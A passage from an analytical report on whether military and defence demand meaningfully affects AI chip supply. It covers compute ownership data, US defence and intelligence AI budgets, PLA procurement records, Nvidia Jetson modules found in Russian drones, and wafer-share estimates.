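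In 2019, companies owned less than 40 percent of the computing power in the dataset, and governments and universities owned about 60 percent. By 2025, companies owned about 80 percent and the public sector about 15 percent, with the rest under mixed ownership. The largest system in 2019 was Summit, at a US government laboratory, with 27,648 GPUs; by March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000. According to Epoch AI, public computing power grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while companies' computing power grew by a factor of 2.7.

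The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) puts coverage at 43 percent for Meta, 10 percent for Amazon's cloud business and under 4 percent for Google's TPUs. Pilz and colleagues think they captured government systems much better than company ones, because governments publish more about their projects. If the dataset held half of all public computing but only 15 percent of companies', the true public share would be about 5 percent, not 15. Secret systems, such as clusters a defence ministry never announced, would raise the true share, because the dataset is built from public announcements, which would not include them.

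Epoch AI maintains the dataset and last updated it in March 2026. Its newer survey of AI data centres, which uses satellite images and building permits, has much wider coverage. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the survey covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing, at 86 sites. Satellite images can help to show how big a data centre is, but not who is using it.

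### Why ownership cannot isolate military use

Ownership estimates assign a GPU in a commercial cloud to the cloud company, even though a bank, an AI laboratory and an army could all use it on the same day. Pilz and colleagues note the same limit in their own data, since public bodies can rent private machines.

The user estimates go one step further, identifying the laboratory that uses the chips but not the laboratory's customers. If an army pays to use one of OpenAI's models on OpenAI's own servers, the work counts as OpenAI's inference. Military use could therefore be in any row of the breakdown, including the frontier one, so the unexplained 52 percent is not an upper limit on military use or evidence of it.

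"Sovereign AI", the closest thing to a government category in the commercial data, brought in 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Epoch AI calls it a marketing term. Governments promote these projects, but companies mostly own them. Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main locations. Some of the capacity may serve defence ministries, but Nvidia's description does not indicate how much.

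Better records of chips might not settle the question, because even a very large military customer could use less computing than the margin of error in the estimates. A ministry that rented 100,000 H100-equivalents all year at $2 an hour each would pay about $1.75 billion, enough to stand out among defence cloud contracts, but it would be using only 0.6 percent of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. The 90 percent interval for Google DeepMind alone is 15 times that amount.

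## What defence budgets and contracts show

If a defence ministry rented 100,000 accelerators, that number would fall within the margins of error of the chip ownership estimates, but the spending should appear in budgets and contracts. These records are therefore the most direct evidence for the claim about military demand. However, they give amounts in dollars rather than numbers of chips, and much of the money in the American records is only what officials have requested.

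### What the Pentagon has bought so far

In mid-2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The money can pay for software and engineers' time as well as computing. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $800 million on computing, that would be about 5 percent of what OpenAI alone spent on computing in 2025.

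The most visible result of the Pentagon's AI purchases is GenAI.mil, an internal website that gives staff access to commercial models. Joshua Marcuse reports in CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) that it reached 1.7 million active users in roughly six months, more than 42 percent of the defence workforce. Marcuse is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, which helped build the platform. In the same period users created 100,000 custom agents and processed 11 million documents. That is six to seven documents per user, which suggests that many use it lightly, though document counts leave out ordinary chat.

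In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with several large technology companies that allow more of them to work on classified networks. The companies agreed that the military may put their technology to "any lawful use". The agreements give the Pentagon more suppliers to choose from, but permission to sell on a network does not commit it to buy anything.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, directs every national security agency to adopt AI faster. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that less than three weeks later the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money but set aside nothing specifically for the AI software the memorandum requires. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Military commands usually buy such software from their operations and maintenance accounts,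 which the war with Iran had drained. Lackey's employer, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to the military, and he acknowledges that it would gain from the dedicated funding he asks for. His account still shows that the government can order agencies to adopt AI before it funds the work.

Known military-owned machines are small by commercial standards. In July 2026 the Naval Postgraduate School in California opened the US military's first DGX GB300. It has 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs, and the school installed it under a research agreement with Nvidia (Edwards, 2026, *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer*). Each GPU does about two and a half times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so the machine equals roughly 180 H100s, compared with a world stock of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

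A month later, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia set out a much larger plan to deploy 2 million GPUs and to supply federal "AI factories" with 100,000 (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). Federal customers include civilian agencies, so the defence share could be anything up to 100,000.

### The $9 billion for intelligence agencies

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for US intelligence agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the story, as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The money was partly for infrastructure that can run Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which combines Blackwell GPUs with a Grace CPU and needs a lot of power and liquid cooling. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, but the administration was already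 moving $800 million from other uses to get computing capacity sooner.

The $9 billion request is large for the agencies that made it. It equals 11 percent of the $81.9 billion that ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025) gives as the total request for the main intelligence budget in fiscal 2026. Some of the money would not be strictly military, because the CIA, unlike the National Security Agency (NSA), is not part of the Pentagon.

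According to the report, the CIA, the NSA and others could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because those versions needed Grace Blackwell chips. The officials who spoke to the newspaper blamed a shortage of chips, but their account suggests that a shortage of suitable buildings mattered at least as much. Classified networks run in separate data centres with stricter security, mostly operated by Amazon, and the agencies had not budgeted for new ones in time. Operators cannot quickly convert a commercial site to classified work, so the agencies would have faced a long wait even with immediate funding.

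Meanwhile, the White House let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos model, although the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Mythos runs more efficiently on the new chips but can also run on the previous generation. The agencies could therefore work around the shortage, though doing so was somewhat less efficient and quite awkward politically.

### The AI Arsenal

The Pentagon's request is several times larger. In its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), the Department of War requests $58.5 billion for AI and for the systems that connect commanders across the armed services. Of this, $46.0 billion would go to an "AI Arsenal", a multi-year programme of government-owned supercomputers in hardened data centres, with extra capacity from commercial providers when needed. The programme would also serve the intelligence agencies, so its budget may overlap with the $9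 billion.

Most of the other named items are closer to software than to chips. The Pentagon wants $6.8 billion to build AI into existing equipment and workflows, $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related targeting network, and $2.2 billion for research.

Published figures for the AI Arsenal differ. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports a plan to spend $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 on construction at several sites and a first fleet of GPUs. The Pentagon calls the $46.0 billion a multi-year investment, so the $29.5 billion may be the first year's part of it. The list of equipment purchases has a $4.2 billion line for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* notes that this line had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026. The rest of the programme's money is presumably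 in accounts for research, operations or construction, some of which can also pay for computers.

The Pentagon put all of the $46.0 billion outside the regular annual budget, in a $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. By late 2026, the package looked unlikely to pass. Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill* that the House had adopted a budget framework with only $60 billion for defence and that the Senate had not voted on one before the midterm elections. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

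Senators did rescue part of the package by moving nearly $69 billion of it into their regular spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, assigns $40.6 billion to long-term munitions contracts, $9.4 billion to the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion to F-35 fighters. All three were in the reconciliation request, and together they take about $56 billion, which leaves at most $13 billion of the rescued money for the AI Arsenal and drones. On 3 December Congress was still negotiating a stopgap to keep the government open, and *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes the full-year defence budget as unsettled.

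Even if Congress approved the money, the Pentagon might not spend it quickly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it.

### An upper bound on documented US demand

The five hyperscalers plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly for AI infrastructure, according to CNAS. Comparing the defence sums with that total gives a rough idea of their scale. The rows overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money twice.

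| US defence or intelligence sum | Billion dollars | Relative to $700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI contracts from 2025, at their limits | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| Money already being moved for intelligence agencies | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| "Sovereign" AI equipment line | 4.2 | 0.6% |
| Intelligence agencies' request | 9.0 | 1.3% |
| AI Arsenal, fiscal 2027 plan | 29.5 | 4.2% |
| AI Arsenal, full request | 46.0 | 6.6% |
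| All AI and joint command systems | 58.5 | 8.4% |

Only the first two rows describe existing contracts or money already being spent, and they come to a fraction of a percent. The AI Arsenal's 6.6 percent is a better upper bound on what the Pentagon hopes to spend on computing than the last row, which includes a lot of software.

The percentages are rough, and the errors run in both directions. Hyperscalers also spend on ordinary servers and warehouses, so the defence sums would look larger beside AI spending alone. If three-quarters of the $700 billion were for AI, the AI Arsenal would equal 8.8 percent of it. On the other hand, the hyperscalers are not the only buyers of AI chips, and the AI Arsenal money would be spent over several years, while the table compares it with a single year of hyperscaler spending. The totals can also count the same chip twice, because when an agency rents servers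 from Amazon, the chips are already part of Amazon's capital spending.

The table leaves out secret programmes, cloud services that units buy from their ordinary operating budgets, and the armed forces of every country except the United States. It is an upper bound on the large public American plans, and military demand worldwide could be higher.

Converting the sums into chips avoids some of these problems. Suppose two-thirds of each sum buys servers, at $60,000 per GPU including its share of the server, and the rest pays for buildings and power. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM and two large logic dies, like a B300. The yields and 2026 world totals are those used earlier for packaging, memory and logic.

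| | $9 billion request | $46 billion AI Arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 100,000 | 510,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1.3 million |
| Share of a year's HBM | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| Share of a year's CoWoS wafers | 0.8% | 4% |
| Share of a year's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The shares of HBM and CoWoS are lower than the 6.6 percent in the previous table largely because world supply is larger than what five hyperscalers buy. They would fall further if the Pentagon spread its orders over several years, since supply is growing. But 1.3 million H100-equivalents is slightly more than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A fully funded AI Arsenal would make the US government a customer on the scale of one leading AI developer, far larger than it has ever been. All five leading developers together took roughly 40 percent of the HBM made in 2025.

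The Senate committee's defence bill equals 3.22 percent of US economic output. The $9 billion request is a smaller share of hyperscaler spending, at 1.3 percent. The full AI Arsenal would equal 6.6 percent of hyperscaler spending if the Pentagon spent it all in a year, about twice the military's share of the economy. Military demand could therefore become outsized relative to that share, but only through the AI Arsenal, which Congress had not funded by early December 2026.

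### Defence's share of all chip sales

US policy papers commonly put defence at 1 to 2 percent of world chip sales. ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* puts total sales in 2023 at $526.8 billion, so the defence share would be about $5 to $11 billion a year. The same article calls the military market minuscule beside the commercial one and says the military needs a continual, low-volume supply of obsolete chips and many specialised ones.

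This estimate covers chips of every age and kind, and it probably overstates the military share of the newest ones, because weapons mostly use older chips. It also leaves out chips that armed forces rent in commercial data centres. Both methods put the military share at a few percent at most, so military orders are unlikely to have caused the present shortage.

Military demand mattered more when the chip industry was young. An essay in War on the Rocks recounts how the US Air Force paid Texas Instruments to produce integrated circuits at scale. Those purchases gave manufacturers a stable income while they improved their methods and brought down costs, and commercial products followed. The belief that armed forces drive demand for advanced chips may partly date from that period. Today the Pentagon has to wait in line with other buyers. In the National Academies' *Why Experts Are Calling for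 a New Strategy*, an expert named Folks says that companies already struggle to buy the best AI chips in the volumes they need. Folks wants the Pentagon to work closely with chip designers so that it can be "ahead of the pack" in placing orders, which only makes sense for a customer without much buying power of its own.

### The case that defence demand is much larger

Budgets show what an armed force can pay for, which may be much less than it wants. Marcuse argues that defence and national security demand for tokens "vastly outstrips even optimistic scenarios for future government supply". He adds that the Pentagon increasingly competes with the domestic economy for data-centre space, power and chips. He proposes that the Pentagon move away from separate government data centres and find secure ways to use commercial ones.

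Marcuse works for Google, which sells commercial cloud services and would benefit if the Pentagon took this advice. His essay belongs to a series with corporate funding and gives no figure for the demand. His claim may well still be true. Government-owned capacity is so small that demand could exceed it many times over and still be a tiny part of world demand.

As a rough estimate, if each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users used 100,000 tokens a day, about the length of a novel, the total would be 170 billion tokens a day. The cluster of 96 H100s in Yuan and Long's cost comparison produced roughly 1 billion tokens an hour, so about seven such clusters, or 700 GPUs, could handle that load if they ran day and night. Real use is concentrated in office hours and would need several times as many GPUs.

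Agents could greatly increase this estimate. If each user had agents that consumed 10 million tokens a day, and the models needed five times as much computing per token as DeepSeek-R1, the same calculation gives 350,000 H100s, or about 2 percent of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. Marcuse expects a shift toward agents, which would make his warning about competition with the civilian economy more plausible than it is for the present use of GenAI.mil. But civilian companies are also adopting agents, so the military share need not rise.

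David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who heads the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, warns that a shortfall in storage and computing capacity "could be catastrophic" (Ma 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). He gives no figure for that capacity. A force can depend heavily on a few thousand chips, so his warning does not show that military demand is large.

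Plans for data centres on military land are also weak evidence of military demand for advanced chips. In November 2026 the US Army offered data centre developers land at nine bases, according to *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). Developers would have to build their own power plants, as the Army will not consider proposals for a data centre alone. They would lease the land for commercial facilities, so a data centre at Fort Hood, for example, might do only civilian work.

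### How classified capacity would grow in a crisis

Average use can also hide a large peak. Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force major and CSET fellow, asks what would happen if the military suddenly needed far more classified AI chips than it had. Her op-ed for The Hill, which QOSHE republished as *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), gives retraining as the main example. A model trained on old data may start to fail as battlefield conditions change, and updating it can take thousands of GPUs.

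Carroll compares two solutions. The first is for the military to put enough chips in its classified data centres for the worst case, as a programme called Stratus has begun to do to some extent. She objects that these chips would sit idle between crises, that buying them would drive up prices for commercial users, and that they might still be too few in a war with China. The second is for the military to arrange in advance to run classified work on commercial GPUs during an emergency, using software controls to keep the data separate and remove it afterwards. Her model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines make aircraft available to the military in emergencies.

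Buying enough chips for a surge creates much more demand than borrowing them through a reserve agreement. Suppose the military needs 5,000 GPUs in a normal week and 50,000 for four weeks of the year. If it owns enough for the peak, it buys 50,000 and uses 17 percent of their capacity over the year. With a reserve agreement, it buys 5,000 and borrows the other 45,000 for those four weeks. Commercial customers lose the borrowed GPUs during that time, but the foundries make no extra chips. Even the larger purchase would be a small part of the world's stock, so planning for surges is mostly a matter of security rules and access.

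Carroll concedes that software controls are the weak point of her plan. Commercial data centres have looser physical security, and foreign nationals may work in them. She thinks the risk may be worth taking in a fast-moving crisis if it cuts retraining from weeks to days. Carroll has no evident commercial stake, but she is a serving officer in a force that would use the capacity. US law also lets the government put defence orders ahead of others, which could help in an emergency that lasted long enough for new chips to arrive.

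Both solutions are vulnerable to physical attack. Marcuse considers commercial infrastructure far more resilient than government data centres alone, which he calls easy targets. But Ma notes that Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Middle East at the start of its war with the United States. Spreading work over many commercial sites probably makes it harder to stop, but it also makes those sites targets.

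### Chinese procurement records

China publishes no comparable AI budget for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so researchers rely on tenders and contract notices. CSET's 2022 study *Silicon Twist* searched thousands of PLA purchasing records and could identify 97 individual AI chips. American companies, including Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx, designed nearly all of them. The records date from 2020, before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

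Later searches found that purchases continued under the restrictions. In January 2024, a Reuters review of tenders showed that military bodies, state research institutes and universities in China had bought banned Nvidia chips, often only a few at a time. In 2025, CSET examined nearly 3,000 contract notices for military AI from the two preceding years, but it focused on which companies and universities won the work, so its findings are little help in estimating the number of chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for stricter controls on chip exports, cites the discovery of Nvidia chips in PLA systems. It also reports that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, but does not establish how many went to the military.

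These records are good evidence that the PLA wants advanced American chips and can get some, but poor evidence of how many. The military can keep its larger purchases secret, buy through contractors or rent computing power from a Chinese cloud company, and none of this would appear in a public tender as an order for chips.

The estimates of national ownership set an upper limit on the PLA's share of the world's AI computing power. China had at most about 13 percent at the end of 2025, even counting smuggled chips. Unless the PLA rents computing power abroad or has chips that analysts have missed entirely, its share must be smaller, because China's internet companies and AI developers also use these chips. If the PLA used a tenth of them, it would have about 1 percent of the world's total, but no published record shows whether a tenth is too high or too low.

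## The chips inside weapons, drones and military vehicles

Armed forces also buy chips for missiles, radios, aircraft and drones, and most of these chips are old designs. The National Academies cite a 2023 Commerce Department survey in which 66 percent of the Pentagon's chip spending went to nodes between 90 and 350 nm, 18 percent to nodes between 28 and 90 nm, and 11 percent to newer ones. Since the Pentagon accounts for less than 2 percent of world chip sales, its purchases below 28 nm would come to at most about 0.2 percent of world sales, or $1.2 billion in 2023. That figure includes 16 nm and 12 nm chips, which are well behind the leading edge.

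ORF America estimates that all military and aerospace customers together buy $6.8 to $25 billion of chips, or 1.3 to 4.7 percent of the market. If 11 percent of the upper figure also went to chips made at nodes below 28 nm, those chips would account for 0.5 percent of world chip sales. By contrast, the Pentagon and NASA bought every integrated circuit produced in 1961 and 1962, and 72 percent of them in 1965.

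### What field use demands of a chip

A data-centre chip sits in cooled air and can draw 1,000 watts, but a chip in a weapon has to fit within limits on size, weight and power (SWaP). According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon classified AI push expected to drive demand for rugged embedded computing*, cooling is also a limit in aircraft and vehicles.

The need for low power often favours the newest process in a satellite or a battery-powered sensor. There is less reason to use it in a small drone, where the motors use far more energy than the computer. Suppose a drone has a 100 watt-hour battery, motors that draw 400 watts and an AI module that draws 25. It can fly for a little over 14 minutes. A new process that cut the module's power by 30 percent would add 15 seconds.

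Military electronics must also survive heat, cold and shock. The traditional military temperature range is −55 to 125 °C, and electronics in an artillery shell undergo more than 10,000 times the acceleration of gravity when the gun fires. Silicon and the material under it expand at different rates, which strains the connections between them. This strain grows with the size of the package, so the very large packages that hold AI accelerators and their HBM are poorly suited to many weapons.

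In space, a fast particle can leave enough electric charge in a chip to flip a stored bit or cause a short circuit. Smaller transistors store each bit with less charge, so a weaker hit can flip it. But they are also smaller targets, and newer manufacturing processes resist some kinds of long-term radiation damage better, so older processes are not automatically safer. However, designers already have test data and hardened circuits for the older processes, and repeating that work for a new one is expensive. The Pentagon still requires some "highly advanced" chips at 130 nm or larger, according to the National Academies.

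Weapons also stay in service much longer than phones or servers. Many chips in today's weapons are older than those in an 8-bit Nintendo console, ORF America notes, and the military is often almost the only customer left for them. Replacing one can mean retesting the whole system, so it is usually easier to keep ordering the old part as long as someone makes it.

Small orders are another reason to use older processes. Developing a modern chip can cost up to a billion dollars, which is $100 per chip for 10 million phones but $10,000 per chip for 100,000 weapons. The National Academies conclude that even a tenfold increase in an order, from 10,000 to 100,000 units, would still be too small for modern chip development. They add that the Pentagon would struggle to design competitive chips on the newest nodes even if a modern factory made them for free.

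Weapons makers can avoid the cost of designing a new chip by using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a commercial chip whose logic they can reconfigure for a specialised function after manufacture. The Javelin anti-tank missile and the F-35 fighter both use FPGAs, according to the Atlantic Council's *Securing a Silicon Pathway* (2025).

The last requirement is trusted manufacture. The Pentagon worries that a hostile factory could tamper with a chip or copy its design, so in 2004 it set up the Trusted Foundry Program to approve secure suppliers. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) describes how the programme fell behind. Its sole foundry was IBM, which sold its chip factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015. Three years later, GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nm, which left the Pentagon without a trusted source of the newest chips.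 A ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries from 2023 still covers only processes of 12 nm and larger. For newer chips, the Pentagon awarded Intel $3 billion in 2024 through its Secure Enclave programme.

These rules can matter more than engineering. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon's security requirements around 2018 would have forced it to make its own AI chips at 90 nm, the most advanced node the programme then supported, when companies were starting to build AI supercomputers.

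Most of these requirements do not apply to cheap attack drones. A drone that flies once does not need spare parts in 30 years, and one that stays close to the ground does not need radiation hardening. Drone makers can buy commercial modules and accept that some will fail.

### What investigators found in Russian drones

Nvidia's Jetson modules are small computers for robots, cameras and student projects. Ukrainian investigators have found them in at least five types of Russian weapon.

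| Weapon | Processor | Manufacturing process | Time of report or find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 drone | Jetson TX2, with a Xilinx Zynq | 16 nm; 28 or 16 nm for the Zynq | before 2025 |
| V2U drone | Jetson Orin | Samsung 8 nm | 2025 |
| Shahed-136 with camera | Jetson Orin | Samsung 8 nm | June 2025 |
| Molniya drone | Jetson Orin | Samsung 8 nm | May to July 2026 |
| S-71M cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX | Samsung 8 nm | August 2026 |

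The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* confirms that the Lancet contains a Jetson module, which helps it seek and track objects. The evidence for the exact models is weaker. It consists of photographs of a captured drone that an activist posted on Facebook, which Sundries' *Russian kamikaze drone “Lancet” equipped with NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer* describes. The Zynq combines an ordinary processor with an FPGA.

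Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists the four finds of the newer Orin module. Most such systems provide only "last-mile" guidance, in which the operator chooses the target and the drone tracks it by camera over the final stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. But in a Molniya attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, Ukrainian specialists say, the operators chose only an area or general target, and the drone itself picked out an object at a petrol station, probably propane tanks. The attack killed three people. The module was not encrypted, so the specialists could examine its software and confirm that it had been trained to recognise such objects.

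The evidence is weaker for the S-71M. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) states only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. The agency announced the find when it released data on 35 components, including parts of a radar seeker and a Chinese camera.

Ukrainian officials have an interest in publicising American parts because they want stricter sanctions. They are also more likely to publicise an AI module than an ordinary microcontroller, so we can't infer from the finds what share of Russian drones use AI. The recovered modules are still good evidence that Russia uses Orins, and Nvidia has not denied it. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells the modules to students, developers and startups, that they are not available in Russia, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke export rules (*Russia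 allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*). After the missile find, it noted that many resellers offer used Jetsons (OODA Loop, *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*). A used module doesn't require a new wafer, so Russian purchases may add even less to chip demand than the number of drones suggests.

Whether an Orin counts as leading edge depends on the definition. Samsung makes it on an 8 nm process that does not use EUV lithography. At 8 nm, it meets the National Academies' limit of 10 nm, but not the narrower limit of the 5 nm class. Under the narrower definition, the Orins in these weapons use no leading-edge capacity.

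Guidance takes too little computation to need a data-centre chip. A compact network that recognises objects needs roughly 10 billion operations per image, or 0.3 trillion a second at 30 images a second. An H100 can do almost 2,000 trillion operations a second.

### How many drones use AI

There is no published count of how many Russian drones carry a Jetson, but better figures exist for Ukraine. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, of which only 10,000, or half a percent, definitely used AI guidance. The analyst who made the count cautioned that the true total might be much higher. Her report, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found real progress in partial autonomy but described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration.

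Early systems also had technical problems. Russia's Lancets reportedly had glitches when locking on to targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In 2024 and early 2025, both sides turned to drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre. Jamming cannot break that link, so a pilot can steer the drone all the way to the target without an AI chip.

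Numbers have probably grown a lot since then. In July 2026 Germany agreed to pay for 50,000 drones with autonomous targeting software from the American company Auterion, five times the confirmed total for 2024 (Chiu, 2026, *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine*). President Zelensky said the same month that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Those totals include drones without AI.

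### How much silicon a million AI drones would need

A wafer calculation shows whether such numbers could matter to the chip supply. It deliberately errs towards high military demand, with these assumptions:

- Every drone carries one new Orin-sized processor with an area of 450 square millimetres.
- One wafer yields about 20 data-centre GPUs, as in the earlier example of a million-GPU order.
- Seventy percent of the drone dies work, the same yield as in that example, although smaller dies usually do better.
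- The drone chips come from leading-edge wafers, although the real Orin does not.
- World supply is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, 3.83 million wafers from the 3 nm and 5 nm classes.

By the same formula as before, 120 of the drone dies fit on a wafer:

*120 × 70% = 84 drone modules per wafer*

One GPU therefore uses as much leading-edge silicon as about four drone modules. The next table applies this to different numbers of drones.

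| Drones a year | Wafers | Share of 2025 leading-edge supply | GPUs the same wafers could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (confirmed AI drones, Ukraine, 2024) | 120 | 0.003% | 2,300 |
| 50,000 (German order) | 600 | 0.02% | 12,000 |
| 1 million | 11,900 | 0.3% | 230,000 |
| 10 million (all Ukrainian output) | 119,000 | 3.1% | 2.3 million |
| 20 million (Ukrainian target) | 238,000 | 6.2% | 4.7 million |

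A million AI drones would need about 0.3 percent of leading-edge wafers. They would not need HBM or CoWoS packaging, nearly all of which goes to AI accelerators. If each drone had 16 gigabytes of memory, like the Orin NX found in the missile, together they would use about 0.03 percent of the ordinary DRAM that SemiAnalysis's figures imply for 2026.

Demand is more significant in the last row, where twenty million drones with Orin-sized chips would take 62 percent as many leading-edge wafers as the four main AI chip designers used in 2025. Attack drones are expendable, so an army would need the same number again the next year, whereas a data centre keeps its GPUs for several years.

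Drone prices make this scenario unlikely. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that The Fourth Law, a maker of AI modules for Ukrainian drones, sells vision modules for about $70. In preliminary data from one brigade, the modules raised the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent. If a 5 nm wafer costs $17,000, as in CSET's cost model, and yields 84 Orin-sized chips, each bare chip costs about $200. That is nearly three times the price of the module, so cheap modules must use smaller chips, older processes or both.

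With a chip of 50 square millimetres and a 90 percent yield, one wafer is enough for about 1,140 drones. Ten million drones would need about 8,800 wafers, and the manufacturer could use an older process. Even if every drone had AI guidance, together they could need less silicon than a million Orins.

Vehicles, ships and large aircraft have generators and can carry more powerful computers. If armed forces put two data-centre GPUs into each of 10,000 such platforms, the 20,000 GPUs would need about 1,000 leading-edge wafers and 1,600 CoWoS wafers. That is 0.03 percent of the 2025 supply of leading-edge wafers and 0.25 percent of the CoWoS supply. Field use would have to grow far beyond any published plan to need nearly as much packaging as the AI Arsenal, the Pentagon's unfunded data-centre programme.

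### Mature chips or newer ones

Kreps (2026), in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, argues that American policy under both Biden and Trump has focused too much on leading-edge chips, while some of the bigger vulnerabilities are in mature ones. Many weapons rely on old chips that nobody makes in volume any more, so the Pentagon's suppliers turn to secondary markets, where parts can be counterfeit or compromised. The Atlantic Council similarly argues that analysts have mostly studied leading-edge logic, and that their assumptions do not fit FPGAs because these chips are so flexible and stay in use for so long.

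At least 84 percent of the Pentagon's chip spending goes to nodes of 28 nm and above, which suggests that military equipment depends mostly on older chips. A factory with plenty of AI chips still cannot finish a missile if it lacks one cheap microcontroller. But the spending reflects weapons that armed forces already have, many of them decades old, so it is a poor guide to what new weapons will need.

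Other sources expect autonomous weapons to need chips made with newer processes. The National Academies expect the Pentagon to need the most advanced AI chips available as it puts AI into weapons, and leading-edge chips for autonomous vehicles and advanced sensors. They also expect old aircraft and ships to need newer chips when the Pentagon modernises them. ORF America stresses the importance of old chips but also expects AI in the field to require leading nodes. Military & Aerospace Electronics predicts more demand for rugged GPUs and FPGAs, but it is a trade magazine for the companies that would sell them.

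The chips found in Russian drones offer some evidence for this. Drone designers moved from the 16 nm TX2 in the Lancet to the 8 nm Orin for much the same job, but they did it long after the rest of the industry. By the time the Molniya carried an 8 nm chip in 2026, TSMC had gone through 7, 5 and 3 nm and was making 2 nm chips in volume. The National Academies put the usual gap for Pentagon systems at two generations or more. If weapons keep moving to newer nodes but stay this far behind, they will reach today's leading edge only after AI accelerators have moved on, and will compete with them less than the trend suggests.

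More ambitious autonomy could narrow the gap. A drone that had to understand spoken orders or plan its own mission might run a small language model on board. A model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each would take up 3.5 gigabytes, and the chip would have to read all of it for every token. The Orin NX reads about 100 gigabytes a second, which allows at most 29 tokens a second. As in a data centre, faster memory would help more than smaller transistors. But a model that also analysed video from several cameras would need much more arithmetic on the same battery, so a newer node would be a real advantage.

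The two sides disagree more about which problem to fund first than about the facts. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wants secure access to old chips for maintaining existing systems and to state-of-the-art chips for new programmes.

The National Academies reach a similar conclusion, but their warning about AI chips is more urgent. They write that many new defence technologies require "very large volumes" of the most advanced commercial chips, but that the Pentagon's current policies prevent it from using most of these because foreign-owned companies make them abroad. Their summary gives no number for those volumes and describes the Pentagon's orders as small and varied. The warning is therefore better evidence of a problem with access than of large demand.

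They advise the Pentagon to become a "fast follower", the first military in the world to use each new commercial technology, rather than develop its own. The Pentagon tried developing its own from 1979, when the Very High-Speed Integrated Circuit programme began paying for cutting-edge chips made specially for weapons. The volumes were too small and security rules kept the technology out of commercial products, so civilian chipmakers pulled ahead and the Pentagon ended the programme in 1990.

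## What past shortages and export controls did to chip supply

Capacity shares and budgets show how much AI developers and armed forces buy, but not who goes without in a shortage or how long it lasts. Past disruptions offer some evidence on both, because they show how buyers and chipmakers reacted when supply fell or demand jumped. Several things usually changed at once, though, so most outcomes have more than one possible cause.

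### The shortage of 2020 to 2022

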